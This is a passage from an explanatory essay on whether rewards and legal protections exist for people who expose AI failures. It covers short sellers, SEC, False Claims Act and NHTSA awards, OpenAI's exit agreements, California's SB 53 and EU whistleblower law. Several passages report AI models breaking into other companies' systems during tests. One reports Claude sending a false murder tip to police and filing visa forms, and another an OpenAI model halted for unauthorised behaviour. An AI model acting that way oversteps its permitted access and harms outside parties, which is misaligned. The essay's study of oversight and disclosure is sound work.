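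The regulators are right that most people who report wrongdoing in good faith will never receive an award. Many will also suffer in their careers for it. This is a reason to protect them as well, but it doesn't justify refusing to pay anyone.

The regulators chose to strengthen internal reporting instead. From 2016 they required banks, insurers and large investment firms to set up whistleblowing channels and to make a senior director, known as the whistleblowers' champion, responsible for them.

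Other British authorities were more willing to pay. The competition authority began offering up to £100,000 for information about cartels in 2008 and raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023. In February 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, said in his first major speech that he favoured paying whistleblowers, and the agency committed to exploring the idea in its five-year strategy.

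The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made the biggest change. It had long paid informants small amounts at its discretion, totalling less than £1 million in 2023–24. In November 2025 it launched a scheme closely modelled on those in North America. Informants can receive 15% to 30% of the extra tax collected if their information brings in at least £1.5 million, so the smallest award under the scheme would be £225,000. HMRC still decides whether to pay. At the end of 2025, Britain's financial regulators still had no such scheme for securities fraud.

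### Paying only when the SEC collects

The British regulators had noticed that such rewards depend on fines. In the United States, SEC enforcement actions fell from 784 in fiscal 2023 to 348 in fiscal 2026. The SEC's enforcement division lost 18% of its staff after the new administration took office in 2025, according to data the National Law Review cites from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

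This decline will affect informants after a delay. Awards from cases that ended in a sanction in fiscal 2026 would total only $258 million even if a tip had started every case, the SEC collected all of the roughly $860 million in sanctions, and it paid the maximum 30% each time. That is less than half of what the SEC granted in fiscal 2023, and all three assumptions are far too generous. The SEC says it is concentrating on fraud cases, which can take two years or more to produce results, so the totals may recover.

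The SEC's priorities matter to an informant as much as the quality of the evidence. It may favour cases about false statements on AI under one chairman and cases about record-keeping under another. The present leadership has called earlier record-keeping cases, which produced $2.3 billion in penalties, a misuse of resources. The SEC (2026) reported that in fiscal 2025 it closed 1,095 matters after investigating them and brought 303 new standalone actions. An informant, unlike a relator, cannot go to court alone over a matter the SEC has closed.

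An informant who meets every condition for an award can still receive no money. On 30 September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a person who had helped its staff understand complex transactions between many entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved the investigators a lot of time. The SEC paid the informant nothing because it had not collected any money from the wrongdoers.

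## Whether short sellers can profit from exposing AI failures

Short sellers can profit without waiting for the SEC to collect a penalty, and investors can sell for any reason, including a dangerous fault that breaks no law. In theory, short selling is therefore the existing reward best suited to AI failures. The closest precedent is a 2016 bet against a maker of heart devices.

### The bet against St. Jude Medical

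MedSec, a security firm that specialised in health care, had examined pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from St. Jude Medical and three competitors, and found St. Jude's security especially poor. Part of the problem was Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads a patient's implant and sends the data to a doctor.

Security researchers usually warn the manufacturer privately and give it time to fix a fault. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters, Carson Block's short-selling firm, after largely completing its assessment, according to Muddy Waters' report, posted on Hedge Fund Alpha. OnMedic (2016) recounts that the two firms tied MedSec's pay to Block's short position, and Cardiovascular Business reports that MedSec also held its own short position. This kind of arrangement lets people with technical evidence but little capital share in a large trade.

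Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Pressman, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, 2016) but closed only about 5% lower (Healthcare Innovation, *Muddy Waters Report*, 2016). A short seller with a $10 million position would have made about $500,000 by the close, before fees. The fall was about a quarter of the average that Dyck and colleagues measured for frauds.

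St. Jude's share price probably fell less because the healthcare company Abbott had already agreed to buy St. Jude for about $25 billion. Investors who expected the purchase to go through had reason to keep their shares. If Abbott had withdrawn, the short sellers could have made far more.

St. Jude called the report false and misleading. Its shares fell another 3% the next day before the exchange halted trading pending the company's full reply, then recovered that day's loss, according to *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report* (Newmarker, 2016). St. Jude also sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation.

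#### What the regulators confirmed

Researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed the report within a week and said it did not prove the flaws existed. Muddy Waters told IEEE Spectrum that this was "no surprise", because the firm had deliberately left out the technical details that an attacker would need.

On 9 January 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the transmitter was vulnerable. Dworetzky (2017) explains that a hacker could use it to change an implant's programming, which could drain the battery or deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory*, the government's technical notice, credits MedSec with finding the flaw and adds that an attacker would need to be highly skilled. St. Jude called the risk "extremely low" and had already produced a software fix.

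Abbott had completed its purchase of St. Jude five days before the official confirmation, so St. Jude's shares no longer traded and the short sellers could not profit from the news. They could profit only in the months before it, when investors had to decide whom to believe.

In August 2017 St. Jude recalled its wireless pacemakers, including 465,000 already implanted in US patients, according to BioSpace. Patients kept their devices and received a software update. No harm from the flaws was known to have been reported. The defamation suit was still under way after the recall, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, written by a member of a team that independently validated some of the flaws.

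MedSec and Muddy Waters correctly identified the flaws but overestimated what they would cost St. Jude. Muddy Waters had predicted that the company could lose close to half its revenue for about two years, Fierce Biotech reported. When the FDA confirmed the flaws, there had been no recall or halt in sales, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The later recall was a software update, while Muddy Waters had expected St. Jude to spend a long time rebuilding the product.

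#### The risk to patients

The main objection was that MedSec and Muddy Waters had publicized a weakness in implanted devices before anyone could repair it. Josh Corman, a security expert who works on product safety, said in The Security Ledger's *The Big Short* (2016) that the report might contain enough for others to reproduce the attacks, even without the technical details. "If profit was the goal it may come at the cost of safety," he said. The disclosure might also have frightened patients into unplugging a monitor that could warn their doctors of real heart trouble. Dr Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist on MedSec's board, was advising his patients to unplug it.

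MedSec argued in its defence that St. Jude would have ignored or buried a private warning. The FDA later criticised St. Jude for failing to fix the security of its home monitor, according to JD Supra, which gives this argument some support. A fix arrived within five months of publication, but nobody knows how quickly St. Jude would have acted on a private report, because MedSec never sent one.

A short seller who exposes a dangerous AI model would face the same conflict. If he publishes the jailbreak that makes the model explain how to produce a poison, anyone can verify his claim, but they can also use the jailbreak. If he leaves it out, investors have to take his word for it, even though he profits from alarming them. He could let an independent laboratory test the jailbreak, but the laboratory would have to work in secret, and its staff could not trade on what they learned.

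### Companies accused of faking their AI

Short sellers have already attacked plenty of listed companies over AI. The usual accusation is AI washing.

In August 2024, the US short seller Hindenburg Research published a report on iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software to businesses. Hindenburg accused it of having "artificial partners and artificial revenue", in the words of a heading in Fortune (2024). Much of the evidence came from ordinary financial research, such as comparing the company's claimed revenue in India with what its subsidiary had reported to Indian authorities. The shares lost about half their value in a day. The company filed for bankruptcy that December, which makes it hard to argue that the short sellers ruined a healthy business, though it does not prove every accusation.

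The evidence against SuperX AI was easier for a layman to judge. The Nasdaq-listed company began as an interior designer before rebranding itself as a maker of AI servers. Its shares rose by more than 1,700% between January and early September 2025, giving it a value of over $1 billion on annual revenue of $2.9 million, according to Hagens Berman's *The Rise of “AI Washing” and the SuperX AI Investigation*. On 4 September, the research firm J Capital, which had doubted Wirecard's Asian operations ten years earlier, accused SuperX of using photoshopped logos and copied product specifications. Its report also alleged that there was no evidence the company was building AI infrastructure, according to *Super X AI ’pretending it's in AI’* (2025).

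SuperX's shares fell more than 24% during trading the next day, a good return for anyone who had just sold them short. But someone who had shorted $100,000 worth in January would still have been down about $1.27 million after the fall. The figures come from Hagens Berman, a law firm that was looking for investors to represent, and its investigation is not evidence that the allegations are true.

The third case relies more on insiders' accounts. On 29 September 2025, the short seller Fuzzy Panda accused Rezolve AI, which sells AI tools to retailers, of overstating its technology and finances. Former employees had alleged that many of the company's "clients" had signed only non-binding letters of intent. Asianet Newsable's *Rezolve AI Stock Tumbles On Short Seller Accusations* (2025) reports that Rezolve's chief executive, Daniel Wagner, called the report misinformation designed to scare investors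 into selling. It also reports that the shares were down more than 9% by mid-morning, but the drop does not show which side was right.

Site visits can produce stronger evidence than either. Wolfpack Research accused the furniture company XMAX of inventing a move into AI and, earlier, of faking $4.6 million in orders to avoid losing its Nasdaq listing. Its investigators visited the addresses of the supposed Malaysian suppliers and found a preschool at one and homes at others, according to Benzinga's *Wolfpack Research Alleges XMAX Runs 'Malaysian Hustle'*.

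In all four cases, the short sellers exposed a familiar kind of suspected fraud. They checked customers, revenue and suppliers, much as they would have for a supposed gold mining company. None of them needed to show that an AI system had behaved dangerously, and if SuperX had no real AI business, it had no AI system that could fail.

A developer can also describe its model accurately, publish honest accounts and still release a system that helps people commit crimes. AI washing and AI failure overlap when a company makes a specific, false claim about safety or accuracy. Even then, a short seller profits only if investors care about the claim.

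### How prices react when an AI system fails

The best-known example of a share price falling after an AI mistake is from February 2023. Google had released an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, which included an answer from Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters reported the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed almost 8% lower, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

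The chatbot's wrong answer about a telescope mattered mainly because it seemed to confirm investors' fear that Google was losing its lead in search. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before Alphabet's shares fell, and on the day of the fall Google held an event in Paris that many investors found disappointing. The error alone cannot have caused anything like the $100 billion loss in Alphabet's market value. A few days later, a researcher pointed out that Microsoft's demonstration had also contained several errors, including wrong figures from company accounts, but Microsoft's shares suffered no comparable fall. Alphabet's shares recovered in about two months.

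The astronomers who noticed Bard's mistake earned nothing from it. A trader who knew about the error in advance could have made about $770,000 on a $10 million short position, but would also have had to guess that investors would treat a small mistake as a sign of a much bigger problem.

#### Break-ins by Meta's and Google's models

Meta and Google have since disclosed far more serious failures. On 5 August 2026, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test gave it access to the internet. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google made its disclosure after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in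 training company's latest AI model*, which lists both incidents.

The share prices on those two days would be weak evidence whichever way they moved. Investors had already learned in July that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done much the same thing, so they may have expected similar news about other companies' models. Meta and Alphabet also earn most of their money from advertising.

Share prices often move sharply in a day for other reasons. Mediafax's *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12% după debutul spectaculos* describes a general sell-off in technology shares on 20 November, when Meta's shares were down more than 5% by the middle of the session and the Nasdaq Composite index was down more than 4%. To find the effect of an AI failure, a researcher would have to subtract the movement of the market and of similar companies, and repeat this over many incidents.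 Without that work, the two disclosures are not evidence that investors either punish or ignore AI failures.

#### Anthropic's first weeks on the market

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a closer test because AI is its whole business. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. In October it reported that Claude models had sent a false murder tip to the police and filed visa forms during tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Less than six weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in the largest public offering on record, paying $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had originally asked for.

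The disclosures did not stop the sale, but they may have lowered the price. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting every promised share, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). However, AI shares in general had weakened over the same weeks because investors were worried about the cost of data centres.

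A more awkward result for short sellers came on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and he called such delays costly, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

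A trader who had correctly predicted the delay and held a $10 million short position would have lost about $1.6 million in one day.

The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) connects the rise in Anthropic's share price to the announcement, but it is unclear why investors would welcome the news. They may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic's models were very powerful, or hoped that Amodei's call for an industry slowdown would reduce competition and spending, or that careful management would prevent a disaster. The rise may also have had little to do with the essay, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and its price was swinging widely.

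### Which AI developers a short seller can bet against

Until recently, traders could not directly bet against any of the leading companies that specialise in AI models, because none had listed shares. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, closed that day at $97.17, and later closed below the $83 offer price for the first time, at $81.91, according to AskTraders' *Anthropic Stock Down Premarket After Closing Below $83 IPO Price*. On 1 December they traded at $109.88, according to AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*.

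Short sellers often have difficulty borrowing a company's shares just after it lists. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains* reports that Dan Niles, who runs an investment firm, told CNBC he had tried to short Anthropic when it was up about 30% and again the next morning, but no shares were available to borrow. Most of Anthropic's earlier investors also have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and its founders and larger shareholders up to 365 days.

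Short selling in Anthropic has since increased, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. The headline suggests an ordinary financial motive, because a price often falls when early investors become free to sell. Traders also seem able to bet against Anthropic through what appears to be a leveraged fund, listed on 24/7 Wall St.'s page *ANTY (ANTY) Stock Price, News & Analysis*.

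Such funds work poorly for a critic who may have to wait a long time for the share price to fall. Many of them aim to move twice as far as the share each day, in the opposite direction. If the share rises 10% one day and returns to its starting price the next, the fund loses 20% and then gains about 18%, which leaves the investor down 5.5%.

Short sellers cannot sell OpenAI's shares, even if a safety failure lowers its valuation, because the company is still private. It has moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It also cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected. Between the two valuations, OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over unauthorised behaviour.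 These events don't show how much of the cut was due to safety problems and how much to the general fall in AI shares.

A trader can short the shares of a company that owns part of a private developer. In June 2026, reports that OpenAI was considering a later listing hurt the shares of SoftBank, one of its large investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Shorting SoftBank is an expensive way to bet on a model's behaviour, because the trader also bets against everything else SoftBank owns. The same problem applies to Amazon and Google, which each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. If a scandal cut the value of a $100 billion stake by a fifth, an owner worth $2 trillion would lose 1% of its value.

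The same dilution protects developers that belong to larger groups. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, is a "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Someone who finds a dangerous fault in its Grok chatbot can sell SpaceX short, but a successful rocket launch could wipe out the profit.

Companies that supply computing power are easier to bet against. In mid-November, short sellers had borrowed and sold almost 26% of the freely traded shares of CoreWeave, which rents out data centres for AI, according to AskTraders' *Most Shorted US Stocks*. But a bet against CoreWeave pays if demand is weak or its debt is too high, and neither has much to do with whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

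### Failures that cost the developer too little

Suppose a researcher finds a serious fault that will cost Anthropic $500 million in repairs, refunds and lost customers. Anthropic's market value is about $1.3 trillion, so the loss would justify a fall of only 0.04% in the share price. A $10 million short position would make less than $4,000, and borrowing the shares for three days at a lending fee of 5% a year would cost more than that.

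Many AI failures cost the developer much less than that. If a model helps someone plan a poisoning, the victim is harmed, but the developer may not lose any customers. The share price will reflect that harm only if investors expect lawsuits, new regulation or a loss of trust to make the developer pay for it. Moran mentions a lawsuit by advocacy groups alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Investors who knew about the suit still bought the shares, but if courts began to award large damages in such cases, evidence of a dangerous fault could become valuable to short sellers.

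An AI failure can also give investors reasons both to sell and to buy the developer's shares. A model that breaks into another company's systems without permission has ignored its instructions, which is bad for a business that sells reliable software. It has also demonstrated a skill that security firms and governments would pay for. A short seller has to predict which of these two facts investors will notice first. This problem rarely arises with false accounts, because learning that a company invented its revenue gives investors no reason to value it more.

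Short sellers are more likely to profit from exposing failures at a small listed company that depends on one AI product. If a company worth $300 million sells software that reads X-rays, and a researcher shows that the software misses a common type of tumour, hospitals may cancel their contracts. If the share price fell 40%, a $1 million short position would earn $400,000. The researcher could test the software against scans with known diagnoses, and doctors could repeat the test without learning anything that would help a criminal.

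A short seller's profit does not depend on how dangerous a model is to the public. A modest fault in the X-ray software could earn him more than proof that a leading chatbot helps people make weapons. He would also earn more by keeping the fault secret until he had built a short position, and patients would continue to rely on the software in the meantime.

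## Which AI failures existing whistleblower laws reward or protect

A researcher who finds a fault in X-ray software can profit by short selling only if a small listed company depends on that software. Whistleblower reward laws do not require a share price to fall, but they pay informants only when authorities impose a sanction for a specific offence, such as lying to investors, cheating the government or hiding a defect in a car. A person who exposes an AI failure can therefore earn a reward under these laws only if such an offence accompanied the failure.

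### False claims to investors

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Both firms settled, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Delphia had told clients that it fed data about their spending and social media into a machine-learning system that picked investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim.

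The table sets the sanctions in four early settlements against the $1 million that a case must exceed before the SEC pays an award.

| Company | What the SEC found misleading | Money ordered | Above $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Use of client data in AI investing | $225,000 | No |
| Global Predictions (2024) | Claims about its AI financial advice | $175,000 | No |
| Rimar Capital and two executives (2024) | Claims about an AI trading platform | about $524,000 | No |
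| Presto Automation (2025) | Claims about an AI order-taker | none | No |

No informant could have earned anything from these cases. Even if the SEC had treated all four as one, the total of about $924,000 would not have exceeded the $1 million threshold for an award.

Presto's case comes closest to an AI failure. The company sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it told investors that the assistant removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that human workers had to step in on the great majority of orders. It imposed no penalty because Presto had cooperated and was short of money. An employee who revealed that the assistant did not work as described would therefore have received no reward, even though the information was valuable to investors.

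Two other cases involved much more money. In June 2024 the SEC accused Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly with false claims about its AI. In April 2025 it accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were doing the work by hand. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against both founders.

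A court order to return even a small part of that money would meet the threshold. An informant whose SEC case qualifies can also claim a share of what prosecutors collect in a linked criminal case. But both companies had collapsed by the time the SEC sued, so there may have been little to collect.

All six cases concerned statements to investors or clients. If Presto had disclosed that people handled most of the orders, the SEC would have had no case, however badly the assistant performed.

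### Software sold to the government

The False Claims Act has a longer record with faulty software. Its most useful precedent for AI is a 2017 settlement in which eClinicalWorks, a vendor of electronic medical records software, agreed to pay $155 million. Doctors could claim federal subsidies for using certified software, and certification required the software to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had instead typed just the 16 codes used in the certification test into its software.

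A developer who trained a model on the answers to an agency's acceptance test would be doing much the same thing as eClinicalWorks. The relator in that case, Brendan Delaney, received about $30 million. He had never worked for the company but was a software technician for New York City, one of its customers. A person who uses a model at work could therefore be as well placed to sue as the people who built it.

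Relators have also won money for exposing security weaknesses. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million over video surveillance software it had sold to public agencies with flaws a hacker could exploit. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold them to federal agencies with weak software security. The relator, a former employee, received $1.9 million. The Justice Department contended that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

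That position matters for AI because many of the worst faults in a model are dangerous long before they harm anyone. A relator who can show that the seller promised the model was free of such a fault can bring a claim before any accident happens.

The largest sums are in Medicare. Medicare Advantage pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, which gives insurers a reason to search medical records for conditions that doctors did not report. In January 2026, affiliates of the health care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting liability, to settle government allegations that Kaiser had mined patients' records for possible diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Former employees filed the suits that led to the settlement.

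Software that wrongly refuses care is harder to bring under the Act. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families accused the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Even if the families are right, the refusals did not raise what the government paid, because it pays the insurer a set monthly amount for each patient. A relator would have to argue that the insurer took money for care it never meant to provide. An algorithm that invents diagnoses costs the Treasury money directly, so a relator can share in what is recovered. Exposing one that sends patients home too early may earn no award, even though it may do more harm.

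### Defects in automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has its own whistleblower award programme. Congress created it in 2015 for employees and contractors of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects, the same range the SEC uses.

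The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2016 he gave NHTSA internal documents suggesting that Hyundai was not doing enough about engines that could fail or catch fire. Hyundai fired him and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia accepted penalties totaling $210 million, of which $81 million was due in cash and the rest was safety spending and deferred amounts. In November 2021, five years after Kim gave it the documents, NHTSA awarded him more than $24 million, the full 30% of the cash.

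NHTSA's whistleblower programme covers defects in automated driving as well as engines, because NHTSA treats driving software as part of the vehicle. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software could break traffic rules at junctions. Whistleblower awards are a share of the penalty, and Tesla paid none, so an employee who had warned NHTSA about the software would have received no award.

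In October 2023, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. An employee who had told NHTSA about the dragging before the agency learned of it might have received a whistleblower award of $150,000 to $450,000.

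NHTSA's programme is the closest US law comes to rewarding people for exposing a dangerous AI system, since it pays for information about physical danger rather than lost money. But companies mostly pay penalties for hiding problems or delaying action, as Cruise did, and a maker that recalls its cars promptly usually pays nothing. Outsiders cannot claim an award, so a university researcher who shows that a car's software misreads a common road sign would be ineligible, even if the maker had concealed the problem for years.

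### Three AI failures under the same laws

Suppose a listed company tells investors that its software finds 95% of tumours in X-rays, although its own tests show 78%, and an employee sends the test results to the SEC. If the SEC orders the company to pay $5 million and collects it all, she can expect $1.5 million, because the SEC normally pays the maximum 30% in cases of that size. Her award depends on the company having made the claim to investors. The Texas attorney general accused Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, of giving hospitals misleading figures on how often the software invented facts. The company denied wrongdoing, and the 2024 settlement included no penalty.

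Suppose a contractor sells a border agency a $4 million model for spotting forged passports. The contract requires the model to catch 98% of forgeries, and the contractor certifies that it does, although its own tests show 89%. Triple damages on the whole price would be $12 million, and a whistleblower whose lawsuit the government took over would receive $1.8 million to $3 million.

The contractor would argue that the agency still received something useful. If the court valued the inferior model at $3 million, the government's loss would be $1 million and the relator's share $450,000 to $750,000, before penalties. The relator must also prove that the requirement mattered to the agency. Under a 2016 Supreme Court decision known as *Escobar*, if the agency keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. And if the contract had asked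 only for a "state-of-the-art" model, with no figure for accuracy, the relator might have no false statement to prove.

In the last case, a general-purpose chatbot sometimes advises people with diabetes to skip their insulin when fasting, which can kill them. An employee runs 1,000 test conversations and gets this advice in 20. The developer never told investors that the chatbot's medical answers were reliable, it sells the chatbot to the public and not to the government, and no rule specifically forbids this advice.

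The SEC has no false statement to punish, the Treasury has lost no money and no vehicle is involved. With no sanction to share, the employee can expect no reward for speaking up, even if her evidence is perfect, and she could lose income. If she loses her $200,000-a-year job and takes six months to find another at the same salary, she is $100,000 worse off. Injured users might sue the developer, but any compensation would go to them.

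If the facts were slightly different, she could be rewarded for reporting the same advice, even though the danger to patients would be the same. If the developer had told investors that doctors checked the chatbot's answers about diabetes, she might have a claim for an SEC award. If it had sold the chatbot to veterans' hospitals under a contract that required safe advice, she could bring a qui tam suit.

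Practice Fusion, a seller of medical records software, took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build an alert that nudged doctors towards prescribing long-acting opioids. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Prosecutors had a case because the drug company had bribed Practice Fusion and federal health programmes had paid for the resulting prescriptions. If Practice Fusion's engineers had written the same alert through carelessness, prosecutors would have had much weaker grounds for a case.

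A regulator can also act against an AI failure without collecting any money to share with a whistleblower. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The FTC alleged that the company's system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid paid no fine, and even if it had, the FTC had no programme for paying informants.

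### The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who expects no reward may still decide to warn people, and then she needs protection. OpenAI's treatment of departing staff made this a political issue in 2024. That May, the press reported that OpenAI was pressing people who left to sign very broad agreements or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). The terms would have indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

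Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised after the story broke and said it would not enforce the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct but many of the risks they feared were legal.

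Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers then found that the agreements themselves might have broken SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids obstructing reports of possible securities violations to the SEC, including through confidentiality agreements. In a complaint that became public in July 2024, the lawyers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* cites the complaint as an example of how existing law can "prove relevant in a pinch".

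OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC has announced no penalty against the company over the complaint. It usually neither confirms nor denies investigations, so the lack of an announcement does not show what it concluded.

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, a person may be paid for revealing an agreement that hides a dangerous model and not for revealing the danger. A company breaks the rule by imposing the silencing agreement, even if nobody tries to speak, and an informant can claim an award if the sanction is large enough. Sayidali and colleagues note that one Rule 21F-17 case in fiscal 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. An informant whose tip had led to that case could have received $1.8 million to $5.4 million.

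An award would have been unlikely in OpenAI's case, though. In 2023 the SEC applied the same rule to another private company, Monolith Resources, whose exit agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000, less than a quarter of the threshold for an award.

### California's two protections

Most employees who could report on the leading US models work in California. As LawAI explains, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers from punishing them for reporting a violation of any law, whether to the government or inside the company. This strongly protects the employees in the first two cases above, but it doesn't protect the one who discovers the chatbot's advice about insulin unless she can reasonably say that the advice breaks a law.

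Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a more extreme example. A company's safety tests show that its new model, once jailbroken, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, publicly misdescribes the tests and releases the model. If the company fired an employee for confidentially reporting the results to the government, he might have no remedy. A prosecutor could perhaps identify a crime after a disaster, but the employee has to decide whether to report before one happens.

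California narrowed this gap with SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models and took effect in January 2026. The law protects certain employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's rules on safety plans, incident reports and truthful statements.

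According to Sayidali and colleagues, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed type, such as expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If the chatbot put 500 people with diabetes in hospital through separate conversations, the law would probably not count this as a catastrophe, because no single incident harmed more than 50 people.

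LawAI raised a similar problem while SB 53 was still a bill, using the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. The legislature later lowered the required number of victims from 100 to 50, but it kept a list of qualifying harms that does not include conventional explosives.

The law's special protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence has to rely on section 1102.5 and show a suspected violation of law. The special protection does not cover contractors either.

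An employee who wins a retaliation suit under SB 53 can get a court order against the retaliation and have the company pay her legal fees. She has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The state can fine companies up to $1 million for each violation of the law's safety duties, but whistleblowers receive none of it.

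### Reporting AI breaches in the European Union

The European Union protects a wider range of people but again pays them nothing. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers and unpaid trainees. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

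The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online channel for reports of AI Act violations in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. For the first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not protect people for reports that concerned only the AI Act.

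Under the directive, a whistleblower may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. An authority must normally tell her within three months what it has done, or within six in justified cases. She may go public if the authority fails to take appropriate action in that time, or immediately if the danger is imminent or obvious. An employer that punishes her must prove it had another reason. National courts can order temporary relief during the case, and a contract cannot remove her rights.

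The EU's whistleblower directive requires a breach of EU law, just as US whistleblower laws usually require a breach of US law. But the AI Act prohibits more kinds of dangerous conduct than US law does. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious dangers to public health and safety. Somebody who reports that a developer has ignored such a danger may therefore be reporting a breach of the law in the EU, but not in most of the United States.

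The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the informant would receive none of it.

The directive usually doesn't protect independent researchers who have no work connection to a chatbot's developer, such as people who test it at home. The developer can still retaliate by closing their accounts or threatening to sue them.

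### The proposed federal Act

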